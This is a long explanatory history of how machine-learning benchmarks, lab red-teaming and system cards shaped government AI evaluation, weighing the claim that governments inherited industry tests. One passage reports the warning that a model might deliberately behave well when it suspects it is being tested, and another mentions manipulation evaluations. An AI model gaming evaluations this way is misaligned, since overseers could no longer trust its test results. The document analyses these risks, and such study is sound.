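# How machine-learning benchmarks and lab red-teaming shaped AI governance by evaluation

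## Benchmarks, red-teaming and the argument that governance inherited them

Evaluation-based governance uses test results to decide whether an AI model is acceptable or what duties its developer has. Governments turned to it in 2023, when they made testing advanced models central to their plans for AI. By then, machine-learning researchers had long compared their systems on shared tests, and AI companies were having people attack their models before release and publishing reports on the findings. Several scholars argue that governments adopted these practices largely unchanged, that this benefited the companies, and that policymakers came to trust tests whose limits they did not see.

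### The tests and their names

In the broad sense, an evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), developers mostly use "evals" to mean automated benchmarks, while other people also use the word for red-teaming and studies with human participants. A law that calls for "evaluation" can therefore require very different amounts of work, depending on which meaning applies.

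A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems on a task. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model earns credit only if its short answer exactly matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into a phenomenon (for GSM8K, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task meant to elicit it, and a metric. The tester observes how the model performs on the task and infers the phenomenon from that performance.

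Whether that inference holds depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Construct validity looks doubtful for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A model may pick John because of a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a model's rank on BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with its rank on reasoning tests than with its rank on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

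A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and a dangerous capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used such tests as the basis of a plan for governing frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-attack, help with acquiring weapons, and manipulation. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model must steer a conversation until its partner, who does not know the aim, says a chosen word. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully.

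A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, for example by prompting, tools or further training. A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation can therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers did too little elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step, so earlier tests on those problems had underrated it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, aims for a score that reflects everything a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, since somebody may later fine-tune the model or find better prompts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the same reason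 for careful elicitation.

Red-teaming means having people or programs probe a system as an adversary would, to find failures. Red-teamers change their approach as they go, whereas a benchmark puts the same items to every model. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of attendees signed up to red-team eight language models. One challenge was to make a model reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that this was a narrow version of the practice, since contestants mostly typed prompts, while red-teamers in computer security try to break into a building or a network.

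The documents in which developers report their results have grown a great deal. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record of what a model is for, which data its makers tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A system card is a developer's published report on a model or product, including its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different safeguards. The card for their predecessors ran to 319 pages, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

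### Who makes the argument

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They observe that the companies that build and sell AI also design and promote the tests, and they object that policymakers treat those tests as agreed standards. They draw on legal scholars such as Bryan Choi, who has criticised the AI work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as ill-suited to such a fragmented industry, and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who has described AI standard-setting as tied up with market processes. The sociologists of science Will Orr and Edward Kang focus on research culture, and portray benchmarking as a kind of sport that ranks competition above construct validity.

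*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which criticizes self-regulation, accuses those in power of capturing and gaming evaluation. It calls on regulators to replace general benchmark-based monitoring with local, recurring assessments that affected people can contest.

Some of the critics work for the companies in question. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, object in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers, buyers and policymakers now use static benchmarks to make decisions about real products. The benchmarks had worked well enough for giving researchers a common direction.

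### Four claims, and what would test them

The argument is a chain of four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. The tests that governments adopted in 2023 were largely tests that researchers and labs already ran.
2. The tests therefore cost companies little.
3. Companies therefore had the main say in what counts as an adequate test.
4. Familiarity hid from policymakers what such tests cannot show.

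Whether governments inherited their evaluation methods from machine learning is mostly a question of dates and documents. A government text prescribing a method that a lab had already published would support the argument, and shared staff or software would strengthen it. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, wrote that the AI community already relied heavily on model evaluation, and they proposed "extending this toolbox" to extreme risks. This seems to support the argument, but they also wrote that very few existing evaluations aimed at harm on such a scale. That suggests governments may have inherited the format of testing the model itself before release, but needed new tests to use in it.

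The inheritance argument would be weaker if governments ran tests that no lab had run, or borrowed from other fields, such as medicine with its randomised trials. UK AISI argues that state bodies can bring national-security knowledge to their evaluations that other testers lack, and a test built on that knowledge is hard to call inherited. Governments and labs may also have drawn on the same earlier source. According to CSET, red-teaming became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations and then spread to computer security, so a government with a military did not need to learn the idea from an AI company. For red-teaming, the useful evidence is therefore whether officials adopted the labs' particular version, which emphasises prompts.

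If a company would have run a test anyway, a rule that requires the test adds almost nothing to its costs, however expensive the test is. The burden of a government's request should therefore be measured by the extra staff, computing and delay it brings, relative to what the company spends on building the model. Testing that is a large expense for a university group can be a very small one for a company that trains frontier models. According to Weidinger and colleagues, one run of HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, over 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of GPU time for open ones.

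A bad result may cost a company more than the test itself. Shevlane and colleagues wanted worrying results to delay or pause training, and suggested that rules could set a minimum period for testing before release. Even a familiar test could be very expensive if it had those consequences. Small testing budgets and releases that went ahead on schedule whatever the testers found would support the cost claim, while long delays or cancelled products would count against it. The claim would also fail if companies spent heavily on tests that they had not run before governments asked.

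It is harder to see who decides what counts as adequate, because the organisation named on a document may not have set the standard in it. The claim gains support if laws and official guidance repeat company methods, or if they let each developer choose its own tests and pass marks. Developers make these choices in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link test results to safeguards, release decisions or pauses. Abdu and Jacobs stress that a company can pick the benchmarks that make its product look good, because new ones appear constantly and there is little agreement on which suits which purpose.

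Tests and guidance that come from elsewhere count against the claim that governance inherited benchmarks and red-teaming. NAAIMES (2026), a network of evaluators, wrote a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, the public or private organisations outside a developer that test its models. The document builds on NIST guidance and covers how to choose evaluations and carry out elicitation. Whether it shows independence depends on its content rather than its authorship, since a public body can adopt company practice in its own guidance and a company can sit on a committee without getting its way.

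The causal link implied by "therefore" in the claim also needs its own evidence, because companies had sources of influence that did not depend on inherited tests. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a developer's own researchers know a model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. Companies can also lobby. Even if governments had invented every test, they would still have needed the companies' models to run them on. The strongest support for the inheritance argument would be evidence that companies have more influence where governments adopted existing methods than where they devised new ones.

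Whether policymakers missed a fault because the tests were familiar depends on who knew of it and when. If nobody had noticed the fault by 2023, policymakers missed it along with everyone else, and the tests' familiarity may have discouraged them from looking. If researchers had documented it but officials never read their work, familiarity may again be to blame. If officials knew and went ahead, they must have accepted the fault because of haste, convenience or the lack of anything better.

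Warnings about the limits of benchmarks and red-teaming were already in print at the time. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that its red-teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks, and that its way of recruiting testers probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It also worried that the term "red team" could give false assurance. Shevlane and colleagues listed overtrust in evaluations among the limits of their proposal. They also warned that a model might deliberately behave well during a test. To do so, it would have to recognise or suspect that it was being tested, which researchers now call evaluation awareness. CSET cautioned regulators in 2023 against treating red-teaming as the whole of AI testing, and Deborah Raji and colleagues had criticised general-purpose benchmarks in 2021.

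The version of the claim in which nobody could have known about these faults is therefore already doubtful. The version in which officials did not absorb the warnings may still be true, since publishing a caveat does not show who read it. Official texts from 2023 that treat a passed test as proof of safety and omit the testers' published caveats would support this second version, while texts that repeat the caveats would suggest that officials accepted them.

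Some faults were found, or at least measured, only later. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. A fault measured late may have been noticed earlier, however. Desai and colleagues published their result on BBQ in 2026, but they credit Ryan Burnell and colleagues with noticing in 2023 that the benchmark behaved more like a test of reasoning than of bias.

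### The rival explanation

The turn to evaluation in 2023 can be explained more simply, without inheritance from benchmarks and red-teaming. Nobody knew what the newest models could do, including their developers, and governments needed evidence from testing before they could choose rules. Shevlane and colleagues called for dangerous capability evaluations because frontier models show new abilities that their developers often did not foresee, so a company could produce a model skilled in deception or cyber-attack without trying to. UK AISI makes a similar case for testing by the state, and adds that repeated tests let a government track capabilities and safeguards over time and adjust its policy.

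Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and that it was hard to learn how a system could misbehave without releasing it widely. He wanted public money for measurement so that later standards would be meaningful. Abdu and Jacobs read the testimony as a case for delaying regulation and leaving industry experts in charge in the meantime. It could be both, since an executive may have an interest in delay and still be right that the tests were poor.

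Testing in other industries also supports the rival account. Regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft all rely on tests, so governments had a reason to choose testing regardless of what AI labs did. Those regulators also began testing before their measures were perfect. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the meaning of a "crashworthy" car changed as testing continued, and in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

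Both accounts predict that governments would turn to testing in 2023, so that turn is not evidence for one over the other. Both could also be partly right, since ignorance could explain why governments chose to test and inheritance why they chose these tests. They differ in what they predict would happen next. Officials who mainly wanted evidence would have commissioned new tests where the old ones fell short, required reports of harm after release, as drug regulators do, and changed the rules as results came in. If officials mostly adopted what was already available, they would have kept the labs' methods after the flaws were widely known, and would still have been using test results in place of rules years later.

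## How benchmark scores became machine learning's measure of progress, 1950s to 2021

Benchmarking is older than the AI companies that now publish scores. It began among engineers who wanted computers to read handwriting, and in the 1980s a US defence agency started using it to supervise the research it funded. Companies took over much of the practice only later. This history complicates the inheritance argument, because the American state was testing AI systems decades before 2023.

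### A shared set of handwriting

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose method was best. As Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport*, Bell Labs researchers Highleyman and Kamentsky built a scanner that recorded handwritten symbols on punch cards. They had 50 people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters.

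They then tried other people's methods on this set. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that theirs recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt it and ran it on their own characters, it recognised 19.6%. Random guessing among 36 symbols would get about 3%, so the method worked to some extent, but much less well than the published figure suggested.

Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. One group's writers may be neater than another's, and a method that its inventors have adjusted to one set of samples may fit the quirks of that set. Neither figure is the method's true accuracy, because each depends on both the method and the dataset. The shared set made methods comparable because they were all tested on the same characters.

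Bledsoe then trained his program on 1,440 characters from 40 of the writers in the shared set and tested it on the 360 characters from the other ten. This method became standard, and Orr and Kang think his use of it is probably the first documented training-test split. A program that stored all 1,800 characters would get every one of them right and might still fail on the next person's handwriting. Because Bledsoe tested his program on writers whose characters were not used in training, the score is a fair estimate of how it will do with new writers, provided that they write like those ten.

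Several laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to send the cards to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and thought a formal standard should be more complete and better planned. Researchers adopted it anyway because it was available. Orr and Kang think datasets typically become benchmarks this way: some people use a dataset for convenience, others then have to use it to compare their results, and people forget the maker's warnings.

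### The Common Task Framework

The next step came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had lost confidence in the researchers it funded. Since the 1960s, it had given large grants to a few elite AI groups, with few conditions. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. A history that DARPA commissioned describes them gauging progress at meetings from the speakers' body language and perspiration. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". Funding for speech and language research largely stopped until the mid-1980s.

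DARPA restarted it with the Common Task Framework, in which research groups compete on one task with shared data and neutral scoring. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA manager who proposed such contests in 1985, while others credit Fred Jelinek of IBM. They mostly agree that Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, put the idea into practice. In speech recognition it worked as follows:

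1. DARPA chose a problem that it wanted solved and set out a narrow task with a numerical measure of success. Teams had to transcribe recorded speech, and the measure was the share of words they got right.
2. Every team received the same data for building its system. NIST, the government's standards institute, prepared and distributed it.
3. The teams ran their systems on recordings that they had not seen before, and NIST, which had no system of its own in the contest, worked out the scores.
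4. The winner got the grant, but all the teams had to share their methods, so the losers could copy what had worked.
5. DARPA held the test again and again, and compared the scores over time.

Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, and the statistical approach won clearly the following year, when five more teams took part. Scoring the programs by counting correct words settled a dispute that years of argument had not, though Koch and Peterson point out that the measure was crude because it ignored how common or important each word was.

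Neither funders nor researchers liked the scheme at first. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that funding officials doubted that measuring a hopeless project would make it less hopeless, and that researchers felt they were "in first grade again". The linguist Mark Liberman, whose account the paper follows, thinks the scheme won people over because it worked. DARPA could start paying for research again because the tests protected it against exaggerated claims, and could keep paying because it could see the scores improve. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour, and some groups joined the contests without any funding. The abstract of a 2011 talk at the meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the common tasks as a precaution against fraud that turned out to be a very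 good way of spreading technical knowledge.

Benchmarking thus served public accountability from early on. DARPA decided what mattered and NIST held the test, so the competitors controlled neither. Officials could follow the results without trusting the researchers' own accounts, which Orr and Kang consider one of the main attractions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) stresses that DARPA had both the authority and the money to make the framework the norm. Raji, Bender and colleagues note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that by 1976 the US government was also using benchmarks, in the form of standard test programs, to help decide which computers to buy.

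The inheritance argument needs qualifying, because officials who turned to benchmarks in 2023 were taking up a practice that the state had helped to create and had once controlled. But DARPA used benchmarks to check whether the research it funded was making progress, not to decide whether a speech recogniser was safe to release to the public. For tracking progress, a rough measure was good enough as long as scores rose when systems improved.

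State ownership did not make the tests valid either. The speech dataset TIMIT, from Wayne's programme, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and the makers classed 578 as white, according to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the published disc. A high score on TIMIT therefore meant that a system could transcribe people like these. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed that systems did far worse on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about than in the contests. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap" and blame much of it on the unrealistic assumption that training and test data come from the same population. A system in use has to handle material that did not exist or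 was not available when its makers trained it, because topics change quickly and people find new uses for the system.

### How companies came to own the tests

Contests of this kind spread in the 1990s to text search, machine translation and face recognition, and were often still publicly funded. NIST put more than $6.5 million into a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Other benchmarks developed without an agency in charge. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began a collection of datasets that anyone could download and opened it to other researchers in 1987.

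MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, was built from government data but not run by any government. NIST had collected its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. Researchers at Bell Labs mixed the two groups and divided them again, so that the new training and test sets each contained both kinds of writer. This made it easier to compare methods cleanly, but the benchmark no longer tested whether a program trained on adults' handwriting could read teenagers' handwriting, which was a harder and more realistic problem. One of the researchers, Yann LeCun, kept a table of results on his personal website. In February 1999, the error rates in it ranged from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for a set of neural networks.

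In the Netflix Prize, a company set the task, supplied the data and scored the entries. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a system that could predict customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and kept about three million more secret. Netflix used half of the secret ratings for a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so a team could not win merely by tuning its system to the leaderboard. According to *Datasets*, 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries.

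A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the 10% target in June 2009 and won the money. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy was not worth the work of building them all into the product. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched and where they stopped, which was more informative than their star ratings. The score had measured progress on the stated task quite accurately, but by the end the company's needs had changed.

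The contest still helped research. Matrix factorisation predicts missing ratings by finding a few hidden traits that viewers and films have in common. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendation by 1998, but they did not know that it beat the usual methods until the Netflix leaderboard made this obvious. The contest also harmed customers' privacy. Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the supposedly anonymous customers by matching their ratings with public reviews, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after lawsuits and a federal inquiry.

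Universities continued to make influential benchmarks. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009, is a large collection of photographs labelled with nouns from a dictionary database. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the labels. The yearly contest based on it ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds. Companies competed hard for the top places, and Raji and colleagues report that the Chinese search company Baidu cheated to improve its marketing claims.

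Language researchers got an equivalent in 2018 with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combined several tests of reading English into one score and one leaderboard. A harder version, SuperGLUE, soon followed. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The next benchmarks were broad exams. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), from 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some of them taken from professional exams. In its 2023 paper introducing the Gemini models, Google reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and announced that Gemini was the first model to surpass human performance on MMLU. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology executives now recite their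 MMLU scores to shareholders. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) calls the benchmarks that developers highlight "flexible narrative devices" that serve the developers' market position.

Academics wrote many of these later tests, so companies did not own them as Netflix owned its contest, but companies did gain control over how the tests were used. In Wayne's contests, NIST gave every team the same published task and unseen recordings. For the Gemini launch, Google chose the benchmarks, ran them on its own model and decided how to present the results. It also acknowledged that text scraped from the internet for training might include some of the test questions. A score produced this way can be honest, but it lacks the neutral referee that made DARPA's scores credible to outsiders.

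### How benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other

Koch and Peterson explain most fully why benchmark scores displaced other ways of judging AI research. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the officials who had introduced the tests at DARPA and NIST, and read archives and old editorials. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five approaches, and estimated how the publication rate for each had changed.

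In their account, AI researchers before the late 1980s could not agree on what a good theory of intelligence would look like, so they had no common way to tell whether they were making progress. Benchmarks let them bypass the disagreement by counting whatever scored highest as progress. For about 20 years, computers were slow and datasets small, so several families of methods got similar scores, and researchers still gave credit for qualities besides the score. Many papers, for instance, plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data.

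The ImageNet contest of 2012 ended that balance. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network with about 10,000 adjustable parameters, but its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million. Other methods could not make the same use of bigger datasets and faster chips. Koch and Peterson find that papers on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013 onwards while work on the other approaches did not grow.

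From then on, benchmarking and large neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy above all, and large networks were the surest way to achieve it. Nobody could explain in detail how the networks reached their answers, so theory and peer review had less to offer, and researchers relied even more on benchmark scores to judge each other's work. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls this a symbiosis. Tables of accuracy alone replaced plots of accuracy against the amount of training data.

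Scaling up also gave more power to the firms with the most data and computing. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Kenneth Church, who took part in the 1990s evaluation movement and later worked at Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters", though NIST's later role in AI safety makes that look premature. Control over the datasets was also concentrated. A researcher interviewed by AIhub compared some 400 institutions and found that about 12 of them had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

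The publication counts show that deep learning took over and when, but they cannot show whether this was due to the influence of benchmarks or whether large networks were simply better by almost any measure researchers might have chosen. Koch and Peterson's evidence for the influence of benchmarks comes mainly from their interviews. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing was bound to improve scores, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. That is a believable motive for scaling up, and several people at Apple, Google and Microsoft described the field in similar terms, but they were speaking after scaling had already succeeded.

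### The case that benchmarking worked

Many people who know these faults still think benchmarking served the field well. According to the course notes *Pre-read*, the statistician David Donoho considers the Common Task Framework the machine-learning idea that statistics courses most neglect. Church and Hestness remember that before it, personalities decided arguments and reviewers gave good marks to papers from their own school. They say the field repeatedly told funders its problems were solved, then asked for money to attack harder ones. Tests that could expose such claims were an improvement. Church later had misgivings about the results, and in *Emerging Trends*, Church and Kordoni (2022) warned that chasing top scores could bring unrealistic expectations and another collapse in funding.

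Hardt's defence is more technical. Statisticians advise researchers to keep a test set hidden and use it only once, because people who test repeatedly on the same items gradually fit their methods to those items. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and used the popular ones many thousands of times, so by that reasoning the results should have become meaningless.

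Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether repeated use of the same test sets had made benchmark scores unreliable. They made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a large group of older and newer models on them. Every model did worse than on the original test, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. *Cold Case* (2019) found much the same for MNIST, using 50,000 test digits that its makers had never distributed. After 25 years of experiments on the public digits, the error rates were slightly inaccurate, but the ranking of methods held.

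Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. If one model gets 90% on a benchmark and another gets 85%, the first will probably also do better on similar new images, but there is little reason to expect either model to get the same score. Rankings can also fail to carry over when the new task is different enough. In the 1990s, neural networks did no better than rival methods on handwritten digits, which was one reason many researchers lost interest in them. Their superiority on richer images became clear only much later.

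This defence works well for research, where people mostly want to know which of two methods to build on. It helps much less with evaluation-based governance. An official deciding whether a model is acceptable needs to know how often it will fail, or whether it can do some dangerous thing at all, and can't learn either from the model's place in a ranking. DARPA could accept this limitation because it was choosing between competitors and following a trend.

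Even the rankings have become less dependable with language models, as Hardt acknowledges. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, so one may beat another because it has seen more material resembling the test. Hardt suggests correcting for this by giving every model the same preparation before testing. Benchmarks such as MMLU also merge many tasks into one ranking, and no method of doing so is perfect. Adding a few weak models to some popular combined benchmarks can change the order of the strongest models. The best evidence that benchmarks worked therefore comes from image recognition in the 2010s, and the models that worried governments in 2023 were of a different kind.

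### Benchmarks for general ability

Raji and colleagues set out the problem of construct validity in 2021, two years before governments turned to testing. They accepted the Common Task Framework in its original form, since transcribing speech is a definite job and a test can be compared with it. But they objected to using the same format for "visual understanding" or "language understanding", which are not definite jobs. The title of their paper refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room and other odd collections, and finally a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

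ImageNet and GLUE are their two main cases. Li had described ImageNet as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the photographs in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced different pictures of a wedding or a spice. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals for tasks by asking colleagues informally, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. They didn't work out which skills language understanding requires and choose tasks to cover them. A high score on GLUE shows that a model can handle those particular tasks in English.

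They thought that making such a benchmark bigger would not solve the problem, because any dataset is a finite selection that somebody made for some purpose. They also thought the claim to generality was itself harmful, because developers could use the score to advertise products that would face quite different conditions, and an average score could hide poor results for minority groups.

This was a position paper, and it did not measure how badly a GLUE or ImageNet score predicts performance elsewhere. Later audits of benchmarks supplied more of that evidence. Still, anyone planning to rely on general benchmarks could have read the argument, and it came partly from inside the industry, since two of the paper's five authors, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, worked at Google Research. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities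 and behaviour in other ways, such as audits, close analysis of a system's errors, and adversarial testing, in which people write test items designed to make the system fail.

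## How AI labs took up red-teaming and system cards, 2018 to March 2023

When Raji and colleagues recommended adversarial testing in 2021, AI labs were beginning to practise it and called it red-teaming. The name came from soldiers and security specialists who imitated a particular enemy. In the labs, testers mostly typed prompts into a language model. Researchers stored the prompts and replies as data and used them to calculate failure rates, which a company could compare from one model to the next. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included such rates alongside findings from outside experts and scores on school and professional exams.

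### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early 19th century. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for its enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s.

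RAND first attempted such games with mathematics. In the 1950s one of its divisions tried to express human behaviour as numbers in game-theory tables but, as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts, could not find useful or accurate numbers. The Social Science Division responded with political-military games, in which people play the leaders of rival countries. Unlike a table of numbers, a human opponent could make moves that the planners had not thought of. Universities and the State Department copied the games.

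Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency, which had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and find weaknesses to fix. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the exercises broadened, and a red team might probe the network, send staff fake emails or test the locks on the building.

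*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, contains an early proposal to apply red-teaming to AI. It describes a red team as a group that plans and carries out attacks on its own organisation's systems and practices, sometimes against a blue team that defends them. The researchers thought the method would suit AI-assisted hacking and adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool a model, and would probably be useful for AI more broadly. They also asked which threat model the exercises should use and how to ensure organisations acted on the lessons. Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2022 document on the risks of the image generator DALL-E 2. The method thus reached the labs partly through people who knew how security specialists used it.

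### A looser kind of red-teaming

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI borrowed a definition of red-teaming as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by teams that adopt an attacker's mindset. Majumdar and colleagues quote a definition written for language models that does not mention an attacker, only participants who interact with a model to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour.

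A security red team usually starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. If a bank fears thieves who want to make false payments, the team agrees with the bank on which systems it may touch, then imitates those thieves and tries to reach the payment system. If the team fails, the bank has learned something about that threat. A tester told only to make a chatbot misbehave has no such specific goal, so it is hard to know what a failed attempt rules out.

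Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, define red-teaming by its imitation of a real adversary. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported the planning that security teams do before an exercise, or a systematic scan for weaknesses, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. The two groups worked almost independently, although most AI products are a model inside a lot of ordinary software, and a real attacker would target the weakest part.

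Security researchers also have an established procedure for handling the flaws they find, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to repair it, and the public then learns of it. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to record every finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. Without this, they argue, red-teaming is only a performance. AI labs often retrained their models on the attacks they found, but they had no agreed duty to do so or to tell anyone.

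Part of this loss was hard to avoid. A programmer can often repair an ordinary security bug with a small change to the code. But Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool classifiers and have made little progress on a fix. Retraining a model against known attacks doesn't show that it will withstand similar ones. A few flaws in conventional computer systems are also hard to fix, such as Spectre, a weakness in modern processors. Engineers deal with them by adding layers of protection and making attacks harder to carry out.

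AI systems could also fail without a skilled adversary. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but admitted a "critical oversight" for this one. Companies wanted to find such failures before the public did. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that they had a commercial motive, because the first company to tame its generative AI products might capture the market. A company with that motive would do some red-teaming even if no government asked for it.

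### Model cards, staged release and outside experts

The practice of reporting on models developed separately from attacks on them. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards because people were finding serious errors in AI systems only after the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets with test results under different conditions, and the US drug regulator had required clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender since 1998.

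The proposed card has nine sections, which cover the model's type, intended uses, data, test results and ethical concerns, among other things. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported for combinations of traits, such as age and race, as well as for each trait separately, because a model can do well on average for women and for black people and still fail black women. They wrote sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They named policymakers among the cards' intended readers.

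Developers still decided what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues did not want the card to force anyone to reveal proprietary training methods, and they accepted that describing the training data might be impossible in practice. The format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reported that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models.

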